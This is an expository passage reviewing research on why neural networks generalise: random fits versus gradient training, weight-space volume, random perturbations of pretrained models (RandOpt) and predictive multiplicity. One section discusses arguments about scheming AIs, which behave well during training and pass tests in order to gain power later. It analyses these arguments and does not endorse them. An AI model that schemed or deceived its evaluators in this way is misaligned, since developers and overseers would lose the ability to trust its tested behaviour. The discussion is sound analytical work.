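Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used much larger training sets and borrowed methods from molecular dynamics, which simulates moving atoms, to estimate how much of the volume of low-loss weights corresponds to each level of performance on new data. In the 2026 journal version, they report that the states with the most volume generally outperform those that SGD reaches, especially in narrower networks.

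Both results could be right if the answer depends on the amount of training data. A network that mislabels a fraction *E* of all inputs will label *n* random examples correctly with probability (1 − *E*)^*n*, so each added example eliminates a larger share of bad networks than of good ones. Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, proved that the average volume of bad networks that fit the training data, divided by the average volume of all networks that fit it, falls at least exponentially with *n*, provided some good networks exist.

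Suppose one random network in a million is good, meaning it is wrong 5 percent of the time, and all the others are wrong half the time. About 3 percent of the networks that fit 16 examples are good, rising to about 99.9 percent with 32 examples. The share of random networks that fit falls from one in 64,000 to one in 5 million. The extra data therefore makes networks that fit much rarer and much more alike.

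Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the idea on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Most of these sets were far too large to fit by guess-and-check. The images came from two ten-class datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the second of which shows items of clothing. Every weight was either +1 or −1. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282 and a wider one 151,862.

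Write *g*(*r*, *t*) for the number of weight settings that label *r* training images and *t* test images correctly. Nobody can check all 2^75,958 settings of the base network, so Pakman and colleagues estimated *g* with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space that physicists developed in 2001. The walk begins with the same estimate of *g* for every combination of *r* and *t*. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, typically between three and nine, and works out the new *r* and *t*. It accepts the move with probability

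min(1, *g*(old) / *g*(new)),

so a move to a group of settings that seems smaller always goes ahead, while a move to one that seems larger often fails. Whether or not it moves, the walk then multiplies the estimate for its current group by a factor *f*, which starts at about 2.718.

If the estimates were exactly right, the walk would spend equal time in every group. If one group had a million settings and another had ten, the walk would accept only one in 100,000 proposed moves from the small group to the large one, which would offset the large group's greater size. When a group gets too many visits, its estimate is too low, and the repeated multiplication raises it. Once the visits are nearly even, the algorithm replaces *f* with its square root and restarts the visit count, so later corrections are smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the square root 17 times.

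To save time, they tracked only settings with at most five training errors, within a band of test accuracy ten percentage points wide. They ran four or six walks in parallel on overlapping parts of this range and exchanged settings between them. The slowest case took 645 hours. The results give only the relative sizes of the groups, so they show how well typical fits generalise but not how rare it is for a setting to fit the training data.

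The fits clustered in a sharp peak around one test accuracy, so a randomly drawn fit would almost certainly land near it. With 30 MNIST images, the base network's peak was at 28.5 percent, while full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, averaged 58.7 percent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. The table gives each training method's advantage over a random fit, in percentage points.

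| Images and network | Full-batch: 30 | 300 | 600 | SGD: 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
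| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve gaps are smaller at 600 images than at 30, but four of them grew between 300 and 600. The full-batch gap for the deeper network on MNIST rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The SGD gap grew by about a point or less for the same network on MNIST and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. All four increases are smaller than the reported spread between training runs, so they may be noise, but the evidence that the gaps shrink is weaker between 300 and 600 images than between 30 and 300.

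Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data grows, and that this reconciles the earlier studies. The conclusion depends partly on how the advantage is measured. On MNIST, a random fit of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. This ratio rose with more data for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. With 600 images, gradient training still led by at least 5.4 points in every comparison.

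The experiment is also small by current standards. Pakman and colleagues note that binary weights made the count possible, but typical networks have continuous weights. The experiment used only three sizes of training set, so any claim about whether the gap closes, levels off or reverses with millions of examples is an extrapolation.

Studies also disagree about the effect of a network's shape. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved SGD but barely changed guess-and-check's accuracy or its chance of finding a fit. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and never helped SGD. Pakman and colleagues found that random fits of the wider network did better than those of the base network in five of six comparisons, and that depth had mixed effects. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets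 wider and better as it gets deeper in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that represents a table of numbers as a product of matrices. Whether the volume hypothesis is true can therefore depend on the architecture.

### Why simple functions take up more volume

The proposed reason that networks that generalise fill so much of weight space is simplicity bias. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that the probability of getting a function from random weights falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, measured by description length. If the true rule behind the data is simple, randomly chosen weights that fit the data have a good chance of computing that rule or something close to it.

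*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with continuous weights and neurons that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a network with 10 neurons per layer computes the right function, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer can compute it too. In each layer, 10 neurons copy the small network, and a strongly negative constant input keeps each of the other 990 at zero. The outgoing weights of those 990 neurons can take any value, because they are always multiplied by zero.

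There are a million weights between two successive layers. The 990,000 that lead out of idle neurons can take any value. The 9,900 that lead from working neurons to idle ones must stay small enough not to activate the idle ones. Only the remaining 100 must stay close to the small network's weights. One small network therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of large networks that compute nearly the same function. A function that needs all 1,000 neurons leaves far fewer weights free.

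From this volume, Madhow and Wang derive a guarantee for a network drawn at random from those that fit. If a network of width *w* and depth *d* explains the data, the larger network, of width *W* and depth *D*, has an error of at most about

*wdWD* / *n*

on new inputs, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants. The larger network has roughly *W*²*D* weights, so when *w* and *d* are small the guarantee takes hold with far fewer examples than weights. The result also survives some wrong labels, at the cost of a further term that grows with their number. It is an upper limit on the error, though, and doesn't compare the random fit with a trained one. Madhow and Wang call random drawing the "dumbest possible" learning rule and study it because it shows what the architecture contributes alone.

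Pakman and colleagues argue that volume should be treated as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than as a separate explanation. As the basic explanation, they write, it is "either tautological or ill-defined". Saying that a random fit generalises because most fits do is tautological, since it only restates what a random draw is. The explanation is ill-defined because whether a network generalises depends on the rule used to test it, as well as on its weights and training data. Two rules can agree on every training example and disagree on everything else, so a network that generalises perfectly under one will fail under the other. The volume of networks that count as "good" therefore changes with the rule.

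Simplicity bias avoids this problem because it describes how an architecture maps weights to functions, which doesn't depend on the choice of test. But it explains success on new data only if the true rule is simple by the architecture's standard. The hidden parities that Barak and colleagues studied are short to describe but not simple in this sense, because random weights hardly ever come close to computing them.

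### The region around one trained network

Another line of work starts from a trained network and measures the region of weight space around it in which networks behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They moved in random directions from the trained weights, measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by more than a small threshold, and combined these distances to estimate the region's volume. They estimated that a random draw of starting weights has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region.

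That probability is tiny mostly because the network has so many weights, which means it doesn't prove that training found a rare solution. If each weight only had to land in the correct tenth of its range, the probability would already be 1 in 10^31,000,000. The region also contains only networks that behave almost exactly like this one. It excludes equally good language models that phrase things differently, so we can't infer much from its size about how rare good language models are. The estimate is also uncertain, because in so many dimensions a few unusually long directions account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimate is to the true value.

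Comparisons between networks are more informative than any single estimate. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the normal way, and "poisoned" a second one by also rewarding it for failing on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended up in a smaller region. The volume hypothesis predicts this result, although the experiment compared only the sizes of the regions, not how often training reaches them. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training draws weights exactly in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data. They find it more plausible that the chance of training ending somewhere in a region is roughly proportional to the region's volume.

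A minimum, or low point of the loss, is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move some distance in any direction, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. A minimum that is twice as wide in each of *N* directions has 2^*N* times the volume. For decades researchers have linked flatness to good generalisation, partly because the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded without raising the loss much, and so take less information to describe. But doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next can change many measures of flatness without changing the network's outputs.

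Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a case where the link between region size and generalisation fails. They trained networks on different amounts of data and compared them all using only the loss on a small data set. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 images and one trained on all 60,000 both fit the 60 images. The network trained on 60 sits in a much larger region, but it labels only about 67 percent of new digits correctly, compared with about 98 percent for the other. So some weights that fit the 60 images generalise well, but they are sharp, and training on those images alone does not reach them.

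Most sharp fits generalise poorly, however. When Fan and colleagues added a few wrongly labelled images to the training set, the resulting networks were also sharp, and they generalised worse. This is why the researchers liken the search for the best networks to looking for "needles in a haystack". A larger training set rules out the flat but mediocre fits, and those that remain include networks that previously took up too little of weight space to be found. Suppose some networks are wrong 1 percent of the time but are a million times rarer than those that are wrong 5 percent of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, the more accurate networks remain a minority of the fits until the training set reaches about 335 examples.

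This pattern didn't always hold in modular arithmetic or in a task of separating points on two-dimensional spirals, where training on larger data sets sometimes ended in regions of weight space smaller than others that fitted the same data. Fan and colleagues point out that this needn't contradict the volume hypothesis, because many small regions can add up to a large total. But that also makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring one region at a time. During grokking, in which performance on new data improves after a long delay, the volume around the network shrank steadily while its accuracy rose.

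On images, training finds networks that generalise better than a typical network that fits the data, as Peleg and Hein showed, but it misses others that fit the same data and generalise far better. Missing them is not a failure of the search, because 60 images contain nothing that would identify the better networks.

### Inferring what training produces from how many solutions exist

Some arguments about AI risk use the number of possible solutions to predict which one training will probably find. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses such an argument about schemers, AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, but only a few goals would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intend. Schemers therefore seem to outnumber the AIs that developers want, so training seems likely to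 produce one.

Nora Belrose, co-author of the Pythia estimate, and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. For any training set, far more functions fit the data but fail on other inputs than fit the data and also get other inputs right. Trained networks still usually generalise, so the number of functions is a poor guide to what training finds.

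Defenders of counting reply that the objection fails to weight each function by the share of weight space, or of possible programs, that computes it. A small example shows how much this weighting matters. A program has to give a 10-bit answer for each of 100 inputs, and its training data are 20 points on a straight line. The program consists of one bit that selects a method, followed by 1,000 bits of content. With one method, the first 20 bits of content give the line's slope and starting height, and the program ignores the other 980. With the other, the 1,000 bits are a table of all 100 answers.

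The data fix 20 bits for the line and 200 bits for the table. That leaves 2^980 programs that use the correct line and 2^800 tables that fit, and each table computes a different function. The line is only one candidate function among 2^800, but its programs outnumber all the fitting tables by 2^180 to 1, so a program drawn at random from those that fit will almost certainly extend the line correctly. Programs that memorise are rarer because they use bits that the line leaves free, just as a complicated function in Madhow and Wang's proof uses weights that idle neurons leave free.

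The reply supports counting as a method, but not the original conclusion. That conclusion depends on the volume of weight space that each kind of AI occupies, which none of the measurements above provides. A long list of goals that would lead to scheming doesn't establish that volume, just as a long list of tables doesn't. A scheming AI might need extra machinery to plan its deception, which would reduce its volume, or it might share nearly all its machinery with an honest AI and differ in a few weights.

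Successful generalisation on ordinary tests doesn't show that schemers are rare, either. The image experiments sort networks by their accuracy on test data drawn from the same source as the training data. A competent schemer would do well on such a test, because behaving well when tested is part of its plan. It would therefore count as a network that generalises, so finding that such networks fill most of the volume wouldn't tell us how much of it schemers fill. Pakman and colleagues' point about ill-defined volume has a practical consequence here, because developers care about situations that their test doesn't sample.

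In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not settle what it will end up wanting. They are right that very different systems can pass the same training test. Even LeNet has one setting of its weights that labels new digits well and another that fits the same training examples but gets 10,000 test images wrong. But guess-and-check and ordinary training are both very unlikely to produce the second setting. Concluding that training will probably produce a bad AI therefore requires evidence about the training process itself. Even knowing exactly how much of weight space each kind of solution fills would not be enough, because on Peleg and Hein's 16 digits, SGD ended more than 13 points above a random draw from the same set of fits.

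## Random changes to the weights of pretrained models

Nobody could find a working language model by drawing all its weights at random, but the odds are very different when the draws start from a model that already works. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained language model, repeated this many times, and found that many of the altered models did better than the original on a chosen task. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it.)

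Near a small pretrained model's weights, settings that improve performance on a task are rare, and finding them takes a structured method such as gradient descent. They are so dense around a large model's weights that random guessing soon finds one.

### How common the improvements are

Gan and Isola define the solution density as

δ(*m*) = P[*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

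Here θ is the list of pretrained weights and *s*(θ) is the model's score on the task, such as the share of problems it gets right. The noise ε is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which is written N(0, σ²I). Gan and Isola set σ to 0.001. The margin *m* is the amount by which the altered model must beat the original, and P is the probability that it does.

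If a model solves 60 percent of the problems and *m* is 5 points, δ(*m*) is the chance that one random change raises its score to at least 65 percent. If this density is 1 in 1,000, a search that tries 5,000 random changes would find about five such models, and the chance of finding none would be below 1 percent.

The reference distribution covers only a small region around the weights that pretraining found. The volume hypothesis is about weights drawn without any pretraining, so a high density of solutions in that region is not evidence for or against it.

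Gan and Isola measured the density around Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose steadily with model size at several margins. With the margin set to zero, the share of altered models that matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 to 60 percent.

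The zero-margin figures are weak evidence that the noise improved the models. The models drew their answers partly at random, so even an unaltered model would score a little differently each time. If the noise added to the weights had no effect, about half the copies would match or beat the original's average score. A rise from 0 to 64 percent could therefore be largely because noise of this size damages small models and does little harm to large ones. The results at larger margins are better evidence of improvement, because luck would rarely produce a five-point gain on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

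### Specialists or lucky scores

An altered model might be better at everything, or better at one task and worse at others. To find out which, Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered models on each of seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They then computed

*D* = 1 − (the average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks).

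*D* is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. *D* rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the altered models are specialists, whose weights help one task while hurting others.

Luck would also produce unrelated rankings. If all 500 models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a high rank in chemistry would not predict a model's rank in mathematics, and *D* would again be close to 1. To establish that a model is a specialist, researchers must show that it does well again on new problems from the same task.

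### The same regimes in a toy network

Gan and Isola reproduced the two regimes, and a third, with a small network that reads part of a curve and predicts the next value. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the curve to any length. They gave the network the start of a straight line and made 1,000 random changes to its weights, with σ = 0.002.

Without pretraining, the network was in the needle regime. The changes hardly altered its predictions, and none of them gave a good continuation. Pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves, steps and other shapes produced the thicket. The altered networks continued the line in many ways that resembled those shapes, and the best of them beat the original network. Pretraining on straight lines alone produced what Gan and Isola call a plateau. The original network was already almost perfect, so no change could improve it.

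The toy example suggests why thickets form. A short stretch of curve can fit several shapes, and a network that has learned them all may continue it with the wrong one. A small change to the weights can shift the network towards another shape it has learned. Gan and Isola say that variety in pretraining appears critical in this setting, but they leave open whether it also explains the thickets around language models.

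### RandOpt

If improvements are common, guessing should be enough to find them. Gan and Isola turned this idea into a method called RandOpt:

1. Draw *N* random changes to the pretrained weights, typically 5,000.
2. Score each altered model on a small set of problems with known answers, usually 200.
3. Keep the *K* models with the best scores, typically 50.
4. Give each new question to all *K* models and return the answer that most of them produce.

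RandOpt computes no gradients and its draws are independent, so thousands of computers could run the first two steps at once. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 79.8 to 87.1 percent. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, reached 83.1 and 83.2 percent with the same amount of training computation. But the comparison favours RandOpt because it votes over 50 answers, while the other two methods give one.

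Gan and Isola also trained a single 1.5-billion-weight model on answers from its own 50-model RandOpt ensemble. It scored 74.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 76.4 percent for the ensemble and 58.8 percent for the original model.

Part of RandOpt's gain comes from better answer formatting. The final answer must follow a particular marker, and a strict checker counts a correct answer in the wrong place as an error. Gan and Isola used such a checker to sort the 3-billion-weight model's results on GSM8K. RandOpt scored 86.7 percent. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems where its answer was wrong. On another 0.7 percent of the problems, the original model was right and RandOpt was wrong.

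Corrected format therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the newly accepted answers. The other 12.3 points don't have to come from models that reason better, either. The comparison is between a vote of 50 models and a single answer, and a vote can correct mistakes in reasoning even if none of the models is better than the original.

### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested whether RandOpt needs to change the weights at all. They first ran Gan and Isola's code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, and confirmed the gains. Their final accuracies were within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown.

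Next they added noise to smaller and smaller parts of the network. On Countdown, the original model scored 66.6 percent, and RandOpt with noise on every weight scored 90.8 percent. Adding noise to just one component of the network's first block still gave at least 85 percent of that gain, whichever component they chose.

Finally they left every weight alone and changed only the output. A language model computes its probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) from scores called logits, which are higher for likelier tokens. Dufour and colleagues replaced each altered model with the original plus a fixed random bias:

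ℓ*ᵢ* = ℓ + σε*ᵢ*.

Here ℓ is the list of logits, and ε*ᵢ* contains one random number per token, drawn once for member *i* and reused at every step of every answer. The member always writes the token with the highest total. For OLMo, σ is 2, so a token whose random number is 1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to a token whose number is 0. One member might lean slightly towards "so" and away from "hence" on every question. Scoring, selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

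On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Changing the weights instead, with the same number of draws and members kept, gave 74.7 percent. The bias is the same for every question, so it can't contain any mathematical skill that the frozen network lacks.

That one comparison makes the output bias look better than it generally is. Dufour and colleagues also compared the two methods on 28 combinations of model and task, following Gan and Isola's original procedure with 5,000 draws each. The difference was within statistical error on 22 of them. The bias was clearly better on three and clearly worse on the other three, none of which was a reasoning task. Overall, the two methods did about equally well.

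Dufour and colleagues also offer a reason for the similarity. A weight change affects the model's answer only through its logits, and a small change shifts them nearly in proportion to the size of the change. At RandOpt's usual noise level, a proportional approximation correctly predicted 89.7 percent of the cases in which noise changed the top-scoring token. But the approximated shift still depends on the question and the text written so far, while Dufour and colleagues' bias does not. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the two kinds of change are equivalent. The evidence for that comes from the accuracy results.

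### Diversity, selection and voting

Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to a procedure they call perturb-select-vote. Random changes make the members give different answers, selection removes the bad members, and voting combines the answers of the rest. They see RandOpt as one version of it, in which the random changes happen to be in the weights.

Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if most answers are wrong. Suppose each member is right 40 percent of the time, and each wrong answer comes up at most 10 percent of the time. With 50 independent members, the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong answer gets about five at most, so the vote is almost always correct.

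For strong models, diversity and voting explain most of the gain. Dufour and colleagues randomly sampled 50 answers from the unaltered OLMo model, took a vote, and got 77.7 percent on MATH-500. That is higher than the score from changing the weights with 1,000 draws, and it required no selection.

Selection matters more when the model is weak. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, voting over ordinary samples reached 34.3 percent at the best setting of sampling randomness. Selected weight changes reached 37.4 percent, and selected biases reached 37.5 percent. Selection can work in these two methods because each member keeps the same random change throughout, so its score on the 200 selection problems can help predict how well it will answer later ones. Ordinary sampling uses fresh randomness for each question, so it has no fixed members to select.

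Selection may end up rewarding a model for always giving the same answer. In one chemistry task, models sort reactions into ten types, and always naming the most common type scores 31.9 percent. In the comparison with 5,000 draws, both weight changes and output biases brought all three Qwen2.5 models to exactly that score. The 1.5-billion-weight model had started at 6.3 percent, so under the density formula, always giving that one answer would count as an improvement of more than 25 points, though the model would be no better at chemistry. Gan and Isola accept this consequence, since their definition of an expert requires only "doing well on the benchmark for that task".

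So for models of up to 7 billion weights, Gan and Isola's gains do not require a dense supply of better weights or distinct experts among them. Such weights may still exist. Dufour and colleagues say they do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and that larger models may have some that output biases cannot imitate. Their largest language model had 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion.

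### Scoring the selected models again

The most direct test for experts is to try the highest-scoring models on new problems. Dufour and colleagues did this with OLMo on Countdown. The best single altered model beat the original by 11 points on the problems used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones.

Luck can produce a drop of that size. If 2,000 equally good models each had an independent 67 percent chance of solving any problem, the luckiest would score about 11 points above the average on 200 problems. Real models tend to solve the same easy problems, which leaves less room for luck, but the highest selection score among thousands of models is still weak evidence that the model is better than the others.

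Dufour and colleagues also compared selected models with random ones on 200 new Countdown problems. The original model scored 67.7 percent, randomly altered models averaged 69.4, and selected ones averaged 69.7. A typical random change helped slightly, as Gan and Isola's density measurements would suggest, but the selected models were hardly better than the random ones. Their weight changes were also no more alike in direction than random changes. In a case like this, RandOpt's choice of which 50 models to keep is close to arbitrary.

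Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the count more broadly, on 18 language models. For each model, they made 300 altered copies at each of several noise levels, scored them on 32 problems, and tested the best 20 again on 64 new problems. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 points on the new problems.

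On GSM8K, an average of 20 percent of the retested copies were experts, but the share varied widely between models. It was 87 percent for two of them and at most 3 percent for ten others. The share didn't consistently rise with size, since a Qwen model with 27 billion weights had 12 percent while one with 3 billion had 87 percent. A model that already solves most of the problems has little room to gain 10 points. On nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input, only 1.3 percent of the retested copies were experts. All these percentages refer to the 20 best copies, so they are not densities in Gan and Isola's sense.

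Some altered models are much better at a task, but they may not be distinct experts. Gröger and colleagues compared the GSM8K experts with a model they had trained on the task by learning one fixed vector per layer, which the network adds to its internal state whatever the input. Of the problems that an expert solved and the original model did not, the trained model solved 1.36 times as many as chance would predict. The overlap is modest, but it suggests that many different random changes bring out an ability the model already had. A fixed vector can also bring out this ability, and it seems that a fixed bias on the output can too.

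Gan and Isola's claim that improvements are common is therefore the best supported, provided one states the model, the task and the size of the improvement. Small improvements are common near the weights of some large models, but 10-point improvements that persist on new problems are common only for a few models and on some tasks. The claim that the improved models are distinct experts has much weaker support.

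### Common does not mean easy to identify

Gan and Isola describe the solutions around large models on their project page as "dense & easy to discover". Solutions can be dense without being easy to discover, because a random draw may often produce a better model, but someone still has to recognise it from its score on a limited number of problems.

Lžičař tested the second property in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, using Countdown and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. A low-rank search tries only combinations of a few directions in weight space, so it has far fewer possibilities to explore. Lžičař gave each method the same number of queries and selected its model before looking at any test results. Searches along fixed low-rank directions beat the selected dense alternative in two of four comparisons and lost in the other two.

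The results looked better when the audit chose candidates by their test scores, which nobody could do in practice. Some of that advantage is probably luck, for the same reason that selection scores are inflated. The rest would mean that the selection rule missed good candidates. Lžičař concludes that density alone does not make experts easy to find, and that the outcome depends heavily on the selection method.

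In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) looked for one good model instead of 50 that vote. Their method uses the scores so far to predict which change to try next. In most of their tests, it did about as well as or better with 200 trials than the best of RandOpt's 1,000 random draws. On the GSM8K test set, with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, it scored 67.8 percent, compared with 66.1 for RandOpt and 61.5 for the original model.

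The more effective search also exploited luck more. On MATH-500, the guided search found the models with the highest selection scores, but they did slightly worse on the test than the unaltered originals. When Cendra and colleagues tested all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run, selection and test scores rose together over most of the range. Near the top, the selection score rose another eight points while the test score stayed flat.

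In the best of ten guided runs on Countdown, Cendra and colleagues found a model that scored 34.5 percent on the test. The original 3-billion-weight model scored 15.5 percent, the models from the ten runs averaged 19.7 percent, and the one with the next-highest selection score reached 21.3 percent. Cendra and colleagues never found the best model's region again, even when they searched the same 64 directions, so a solution that good may still be rare in a neighbourhood where smaller improvements are common.

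## Retraining the same model and comparing the results

Cendra and colleagues could tell that their best model was unusual because they had run the same search ten times. Researchers can also repeat the whole training process with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only one source of randomness, and compare the results.

Researchers usually change the random seed, the starting number that determines a program's random draws. In training, these draws set the initial weights, the order in which the network sees the examples and, with dropout, which neurons the program switches off at each step. Researchers can also draw a new sample of training data, which shows how much the result depends on the particular examples collected. Each successful run is one draw from *q*(*x* | *A*), the distribution of successful runs over the acceptable set.

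### The Rashomon set and its tolerance

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes Breiman's definition, "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. Breiman credited McCullagh and Nelder with noticing the effect in 1989. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise:

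*R*(ε) = {*h* in *H* : *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε}.

Here *H* is the class of models under consideration, *L*(*h*) is the error of model *h* on the data, *h*\* is the one with the lowest error, and ε is the tolerance. Nobody can list this set for a neural network, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those whose error is within ε of the lowest in the pool. If the networks they keep make different predictions for the same case, the task shows predictive multiplicity.

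The choice of ε should depend partly on how precisely the test measures error, though many studies use a round number such as one percentage point. With *n* test cases and a true error rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 cases and a 10 percent error rate, that is 0.95 points. Suppose one model makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases and another makes 80 on a different 1,000. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 12 percent of the time.

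Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive. If they share 75 errors, the first model alone is wrong on 25 cases and the second alone on 5. Only those 30 cases distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, each of the 30 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tries. This calculation, called McNemar's test, is more sensitive because it excludes the shared errors, which would otherwise add noise. If the models shared only 10 errors, the split would be 90 to 70, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about one time in eight.

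Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, applied both approaches to medical images. They trained 1,500 classifiers, 50 for each combination of data set and architecture. Within each group of 50, only the random initial weights of the last layer differed. They first treated two networks as indistinguishable if the confidence intervals around their error rates overlapped. On breast ultrasound, with 156 test images, the best network of one architecture had an error of 9.6 percent, and another network would have needed an error of 21.8 percent to count as distinguishably worse. On abdominal CT scans, with 8,825 test images, these figures were 4.0 and 4.9 percent for another architecture. By this standard, only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments were distinguishably worse than the best in their group.

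McNemar's test distinguished many more of them. On the CT scans, only 12.2 percent of the other networks in that group were indistinguishable from the best one. That probably exaggerates the differences, because some of the best network's lead is likely luck. When Lockfisch and colleagues used the first network they had trained as the reference, 67.3 percent were indistinguishable from it. Networks that the test can't distinguish may still differ in quality, since a test with 156 images can easily miss a gap of ten points.

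### Four levels of difference

The first level of comparison is the weights. Two runs can reach the same solution with different weights, because swapping neurons within a hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer with *h* hidden neurons therefore has *h*! weight settings that compute the same function. Ten neurons give 3,628,800 settings, and two layers of 256 neurons give more than 10^1,013.

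The second level is the function the network computes, which researchers can compare only on the inputs they test. The third is the internal method, which may differ between networks that give the same outputs. The fourth is behaviour on new data, especially on kinds of input that the training data didn't cover. Researchers call a task underspecified when the training data and the usual test don't determine that behaviour.

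### Disagreement about individual cases

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built possible replacements from records of 17,542 releases. Each was a scoring system that gave an inmate points for up to 43 features and predicted reoffending if the total passed a threshold. They ran an optimisation program with ten random seeds and collected 78 systems within a tolerance of one percentage point.

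The points that these systems gave to each feature varied widely, but their predictions were much more alike. On 1,881 people released in 2019, all 78 systems agreed about nearly 70 percent, and two systems drawn at random agreed about a random person 91 percent of the time. Singh and Castillo derived a lower bound on this pairwise agreement from the models' average error. For 78 models that are each wrong 35 percent of the time, the bound is only about 54 percent. The real systems agreed more because they mostly made the same errors.

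The systems disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. For them, the prediction could depend on which of the 78 systems the prison adopted. Singh and Castillo suggest that the systems may have agreed so often partly because they had to meet further requirements. All of them had similar differences in error rates between demographic groups, and none could lower a person's score for a feature that indicates higher risk. Adding requirements to the stated criterion shrinks the acceptable set and can leave less room for arbitrary selection.

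The same predictions can seem stable or unstable depending on the measure. Pairs of systems disagreed 9 percent of the time, but about 30 percent of people had at least one system that disagreed with the rest. The second figure, often called ambiguity, can only rise as researchers add models, while the first has no such tendency. The effective number of answers is based on pairwise agreement, which here is 91 percent.

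In the medical study, the share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2 percent for one architecture on blood cells to 50 percent for another on breast ultrasound. The runs differed only in the last layer's initial weights, so retraining whole networks from random weights might produce more disagreement. On some images, particularly chest X-rays, all 50 networks made the same error, and comparing runs can't reveal those errors.

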